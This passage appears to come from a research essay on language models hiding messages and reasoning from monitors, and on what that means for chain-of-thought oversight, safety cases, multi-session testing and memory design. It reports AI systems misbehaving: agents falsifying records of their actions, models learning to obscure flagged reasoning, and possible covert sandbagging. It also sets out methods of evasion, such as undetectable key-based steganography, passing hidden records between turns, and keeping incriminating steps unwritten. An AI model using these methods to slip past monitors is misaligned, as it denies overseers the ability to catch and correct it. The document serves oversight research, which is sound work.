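The last step, reconstruction, can introduce convincing errors. On a question about the US secretary of state in 2009, the model's reasoning correctly named Hillary Clinton, but the reconstruction began with Condoleezza Rice. In another example, the reasoning gave Sally Ride's birthplace as California, and the reconstruction changed it to Sacramento. A reader who saw only the reconstruction could mistake the smaller model's guess for the first model's reasoning.

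Fang and Marks trained their model on translations of English reasoning, which may explain why English words remained in its middle layers. A code that develops during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English as closely. Their method also hasn't been tried on a message hidden in an ordinary paragraph. If the paragraph were about otters, the logit lens would probably show mostly words about otters.

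### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if hidden messages are rare. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 contains a hidden message, and that a detector catches 95% of those replies but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. Among a million replies, the results would be:

| | Hidden message | No hidden message | Total |
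|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, which is less than 1%. In general, if b is the share of replies with a hidden message, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary replies it flags, then

P(hidden message | alarm) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

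For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary replies. A second check with the same error rates as the first detector would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, if the two made unrelated mistakes. Two monitors that both react to odd wording would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would help less.

The same detector is much more useful for checking a model that someone has reason to suspect. If half of that model's replies contained hidden messages, about 99% of the alarms would be real.

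A developer can also compare how often the detector flags two models, without deciding which alarms are real. Suppose the detector flags 100 of 10,000 replies from an older, trusted model and 500 of 10,000 from a new one. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Unless some other change in the new model's style sets off the detector, about 4% of the new model's replies contain something hidden (0.04 / 0.94). Nobody knows b for actual chat models, and the detection experiments use text in which the researchers planted the messages.

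### When no test on the text can work

Some hidden messages are impossible to detect from the text in any practical amount of time. Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, proves this for a method that uses a secret key. Normally, the software picks each token with a fresh random number. Zamir's method instead calculates these numbers from the key and the message. They look random to anyone without the key, so each reply looks like one the model could have written without a hidden message.

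To define this precisely, let D be any test that runs in a feasible time. D can send the system as many prompts as that time allows, and then has to say whether the system is hiding messages. Write λ for the length of the key. The method is undetectable if, for every such test,

|P(D says "hiding" | ordinary model) − P(D says "hiding" | hiding model)| ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. With a long enough key, the test does practically no better than guessing. Cryptographers call the two kinds of output computationally indistinguishable. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) uses much the same definition. In terms of the earlier example, s and f are practically equal, so an alarm gives no information about whether a reply contains a message.

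The method also needs enough randomness in the text. If a model gives a particular reply with probability P, that reply can hide at most about −log₂ P bits. A model that always gives the same reply to a prompt can't hide anything this way, and a yes-or-no answer can hide at most one bit on average.

In theory, longer replies can hide much more information. Roger and Greenblatt measured an average of 783 bits of randomness in Llama 2 7B's answers to general instructions and 521 bits in its answers to maths questions. Practical methods use only part of this randomness. Zamir hid a user's two initials, which took 10 bits, in an email of several paragraphs. Newer models may be able to hide less, since *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) notes that modern language models tend to give one next token a very high probability.

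A message that nobody can detect may still be easy to destroy. Zamir's method is not very robust to editing, and completely rephrasing the text should remove the message.

A model writing to its own later turns would have trouble meeting the conditions of the proof. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) describes another method of this kind, which requires the sender and receiver to already share a secret key, the model, the preceding text and a generator of random-looking numbers. A later turn has the model and usually the preceding text, but no obvious source for the key. The user could see a key in the transcript, and the provider could see one in private reasoning kept between turns. The model could also put the hidden message itself in that reasoning, without needing a key. If the model derived a key from its weights, anyone who could run the same model with the same instructions could derive it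 too.

The model also doesn't control the random numbers. To hide a message by itself, it would have to change its probabilities in each run so that the replies still looked normal across many runs. It would also have to do the cryptographic calculations without mistakes, in its layers or in its private reasoning, and o3-mini made basic errors even with much simpler codes. The later turn would then need some indication that there was a message, and the text would have to reach it unedited.

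An attacker who controlled the software around the model could meet the conditions much more easily, because the software could store the key and choose the tokens. But software that can store a key between turns can also store the secret itself, so the model would not need to hide it in the text.

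## Consequences for oversight

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says monitoring written reasoning has been the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its safety training carries over to new situations. Hidden messages weaken part of the argument for this approach.

### Why reading might be enough

To make a safety case, a developer sets out evidence and reasoning to show that its AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes one in two parts. The developer shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made one possible. For a model that works over many turns, the argument needs three premises:

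1. A dangerous plan takes more steps than the model can work out without writing.
2. The steps appear in text that the monitor receives and can understand.
3. Nothing else carries over from one turn or session to the next.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons for optimism. Current language models are designed in a way that requires them to write out their thinking on difficult tasks, and they have difficulty suppressing information even when told to. The table shows what could undermine each reason.

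| Ability or design | Premise it threatens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working without notes | Dangerous plans need written steps | The model can do more before it has to write |
| Steganographic reasoning | Monitors can understand the steps | The text seems to be about something else |
| Steganographic messaging | Nothing else carries over | A later turn recovers information that the monitor missed |
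| Private reasoning kept between turns | Nothing else carries over | The next turn has text that an outside auditor lacks |

Messaging could also help a model plan without writing readable steps. If a model could work out three steps internally, hide the result in its reply and continue from there on the next turn, it could complete sixty steps over twenty replies. It would not have to read and update its hidden notes within a single reply, which models have mostly failed to do. Errors would still be a serious obstacle, because at the 81.1% success rate that GPT-5.2 had when carrying its eight-bit record, the record would survive twenty handovers only 1.5% of the time (0.811²⁰). But a test of what the model can do in one reply would not detect this ability.

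### The argument from absence

If an ability requires written reasoning and that reasoning never appears, the model presumably isn't using the ability. Schulz and colleagues say that ruling out steganographic reasoning is essential to this argument. For the argument to hold, the written reasoning doesn't have to be a complete or accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Schulz points out that irrelevant passages are harmless as long as the model can't reason about the dangerous task without the monitor noticing.

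The strength of the argument depends on how often the monitor misses things. Let b be the probability that the model is doing the reasoning in question, m the probability that the monitor misses it, and f the monitor's false alarm rate. Then

P(reasoning | no alarm) = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has passed hidden information to a later turn, and that the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of the cases where it hasn't. If the monitor misses 5% of real cases, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of hidden information from 1% to about 0.05%. If it misses half, the probability falls to about 0.5%. If it misses 99%, the monitor is no better than random and the probability stays at 1%.

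Developers have to measure a monitor's miss rate directly, because readable reasoning doesn't guarantee a low one. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment on security flaws in which the monitor did no better than always guessing the most common category, even though it had the correct answer to compare with the model's reasoning.

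The absence of an alarm is already weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose). *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes GPT-6 Astra's system card, in which OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that written reasoning can leave out important influences even when the model can't answer without it. They gave Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models difficult problems, such as diagnosing a patient, with and without a particular detail. If a model is right with probability p₁ when it has the detail and p₀ when it doesn't, the detail influenced at least this fraction of its correct answers:

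R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, R is 20%. The researchers counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer immediately. Among correct diagnoses that met this condition, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

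For example, a model might need to write out steps to convert laboratory values but be able to take the patient's sex into account in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the model has to spend many consecutive passes on what the monitor is looking for. Absence from the text is therefore stronger evidence against a long plan than against a small influence on a decision. A hidden record that a later turn only has to read and act on could be such an influence.

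*Astra is hard to monitor* also argues that a model could evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning, whereas OpenAI suggests that Astra can probably do so only on tasks that don't. The model could write out the innocent parts of a plan and work out only the incriminating part internally. Similarly, a person plotting a revolution could write down train times in a notebook that the secret police will read, and keep the purpose of the trips in their head. Monitors that also read the model's actions have a better chance of catching this. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted in the same post, says that the company uses such monitors and that they still work reliably.

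### Testing over several sessions

A test that starts every conversation with no record of earlier ones can't find behaviour that depends on them. In Salem and colleagues' time bomb, only one of the 256 possible records triggers the cryptocurrency recommendation, the one containing all eight signs of business trouble. Every new conversation starts with an empty record, so a tester could run a million separate conversations without triggering the recommendation, unless a single message contained all eight signs.

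OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole runs.

Salem and colleagues propose tests that follow information through several turns, paraphrases and translations. To find behaviour that depends on hidden state, a multi-session test would have to vary at least four things:

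- The earlier sessions, including their number, subjects and order.
- The writer of the returning text, which could be the same model, a different model or a person.
- What happens to the text on the way. Someone might shorten or translate it, or bring back an old version.
- The other stores available, such as memory files and private reasoning from earlier turns.

Testers could not try every history, because eight sessions with 20 possible subjects each allow 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, sequences of subjects alone. They would have to concentrate on histories that resemble real use and on combinations they have reason to suspect.

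The last request should stay the same so that any change in behaviour comes from the history. Salem and colleagues suggest replacing the model's own text with another model's. This also changes the style, so the tester should try both texts with and without rewriting. If B is the behaviour of interest, the comparison is

D = [P(B | own text) − P(B | own text, rewritten)] − [P(B | other text) − P(B | other text, rewritten)].

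If a code in the model's own wording causes the behaviour, rewriting that text should change the behaviour more than rewriting the other model's text does, so D will differ from zero. D could still be zero if the code survives rewriting.

Detecting rare behaviour would require many runs. A tester would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% between just two of these versions. A clean result would apply only to histories like the ones tested. OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's system card after release, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

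Salem and colleagues also recommend repeating the tests after release, since a model's text keeps accumulating in the world. They think training to remove a time bomb would also have to continue after release, because developers probably can't reproduce the accumulated text beforehand.

### Where to let a model keep its notes

Developers can reduce the risk from hidden messages by changing what a later turn receives. Each option has a cost.

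| Design | Benefit for oversight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard private reasoning after each turn | Later turns can't use private plans | The model loses useful notes |
| Keep private reasoning where monitors can read it | Monitors can search for secrets in plain words | Inputs get longer, and outsiders usually lack access |
| Give the model a declared private memory | Monitors get short notes and a record of changes | The model may forget to update the notes or may reveal them |
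| Rewrite text before reuse | Rewriting destroys many codes nobody has found | The text may lose facts, and codes in its meaning may survive |
| Track which inputs a model wrote | Investigators can see where a message might have come from | Copying and editing can break the trail |

A provider can leave a model's private reasoning out of the next turn's input and still save a copy for monitors. However, omitting the reasoning gives the model an innocent reason to put notes in its replies, since it has nowhere else to keep them.

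Kocakir and Ugurdag note that keeping the reasoning in the input takes about ten times as much context as a separate memory. Outside auditors also need access to the reasoning, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend giving it to qualified third parties, along with details of the model's design. They acknowledge that competitors could use raw reasoning to train their own models and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. They also recommend disclosing measures of how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much reading the reasoning helps monitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some, but not all, of this information.

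If a model has a declared place to keep notes, its memory is easier to inspect because the notes are short. Private notes also greatly improved models' scores at Hangman. A model could still hide a second record in its replies, but this would be harder to explain as an innocent attempt to remember something when it already has a place for notes.

Rewriting reduces how much information gets through, but Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this may not reduce the harm. Two agents that share enough background knowledge can both recognise which fact would do the most damage, so the sender has to transmit only its value. Whether a person is likely to default on a loan, for instance, takes one bit. A limit on information therefore limits harm only if one of these conditions holds:

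- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to reveal.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact.
- The remaining channel is too small to carry even that fact.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may also have to limit what agents can do with a message that gets through. For example, an agent that handles loan files might not be allowed to act on an application by itself. Schroeder de Witt also warns that agents able to verify who wrote a message will recognise an investigator posing as one of them. The OpenAI agents on the July message board had already begun to sign their messages.

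Tracking the origin of text would help an investigator work out how a hidden record reached a model, but the amount of AI-written text makes this difficult. Salem and colleagues cite statements by senior Microsoft and Google executives that AI writes or helps to write 20–30% of the companies' new code. A model could mark its own text with a watermark, a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise, but Salem and colleagues classify watermarks that a model learns to write as a form of implicit memory. A separate label attached by the surrounding software would be safer.

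For most products, a declared memory with a log of changes seems the best starting point, because it keeps useful notes where monitors can read them. Rewriting all text would damage too many ordinary replies, but that damage may be acceptable when text passes between agents that handle sensitive data.

### Keeping a secret that the user can check

A system can also keep a secret from the user without asking the model to remember it. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose Commit-Score-Reveal, a scheme that does this for the game Bulls-and-Cows. It uses the SHA256 hash function to make a fingerprint of the secret number. Finding another input with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

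1. The server randomly draws a secret number s and a salt ρ, which is a random string of 128 bits.
2. It stores both outside the conversation, where the model can't read them, and calculates the fingerprint h = SHA256(ρ‖s), where ‖ means joining the two together.
3. The model tells the user that the number is fixed and gives the fingerprint.
4. When the user guesses, the server calculates the score and the model reports it.
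5. When the game ends, the server reveals s and ρ. The user's app calculates the fingerprint again and checks that it matches.

The salt stops the user from finding the number early. Without it, a program could calculate the fingerprints of all 27,216 possible numbers almost instantly and see which one matched. The fingerprint keeps the host from changing the number, and once the user knows the number, they can check every score.

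In a voice game, the model could read out the first few characters of the fingerprint while the app shows the rest. The user needs the full fingerprint for a reliable check, because eight characters hold only 32 bits. A dishonest host could find another number and salt that match those characters in about four billion tries, which would take a modern graphics card seconds.

The server should also choose the salt. A model that chose its own could hide a message in it, since nobody expects a random string to make sense.

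Commit-Score-Reveal hides the number from the user and the model, but the company running the server can still inspect it. The scheme requires one call to the server for each guess. Putting the number in a hidden instruction to the model avoids these calls, but the model might then reveal the number or miscalculate a score, and the user couldn't check that the number had stayed the same. If neither option is available, Kocakir and Ugurdag think the assistant should admit that it can't keep a secret number and offer to be the guesser.

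The scheme works because the secret is fixed at the start and a simple program can calculate every reply. A similar scheme would be much harder to build for a negotiator's private strategy, which changes during the conversation and has no exact rule for what to say next.

### Unwatched places or pressure to conceal?

The 2026 message boards support the view that plain messages in places nobody monitors are the more immediate danger. Some of the agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they left their reasoning undisguised. Schulz and colleagues also had difficulty teaching models steganographic reasoning, which supports the same view. On this view, developers should first make sure that their monitors cover everything. OpenAI has moved in this direction. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it now monitors every session in which customers'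 copies of Astra use tools, which takes significant computing power.

Others worry more that monitoring will teach models to conceal things. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more cheating than reading only its actions and outputs. But when they penalised a model in training for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to obscure that reasoning. Pachocki says that OpenAI has tried to avoid this by not supervising the reasoning in training. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look acceptable.

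That separation is becoming harder to maintain. Pachocki says that models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described their poor control as reassuring. By September, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time in passages of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

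Korbak attributes Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and says that neither direct pressure on the reasoning nor a change in design explains it. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for greater intelligence alone to explain. It points to a design feature called recurrent depth, which lets a model do more thinking without writing it down, although OpenAI says the effect is small. It also suggests that models may be learning from their training data that companies read their reasoning. If greater intelligence is the main cause, keeping monitors out of training won't be enough to preserve readable reasoning.

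Developers can respond to both concerns by monitoring more places while keeping the alarms out of the training reward. Some pressure to conceal information would remain, because Astra already writes less when told about a monitor, and a company that releases the version that sets off the fewest alarms is still selecting for models that avoid them. But choosing one version out of 16 applies at most four bits of selection (log₂ 16), while reinforcement learning can reward concealment over thousands of training steps.

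Publicity may also encourage companies to keep models readable, but Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released Astra after reporting that it was harder to monitor. Google DeepMind has also said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible.

Another option is to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this worked in several settings, including on models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper leaves open whether the improvement would last through further training or in a model trying to evade its monitor.
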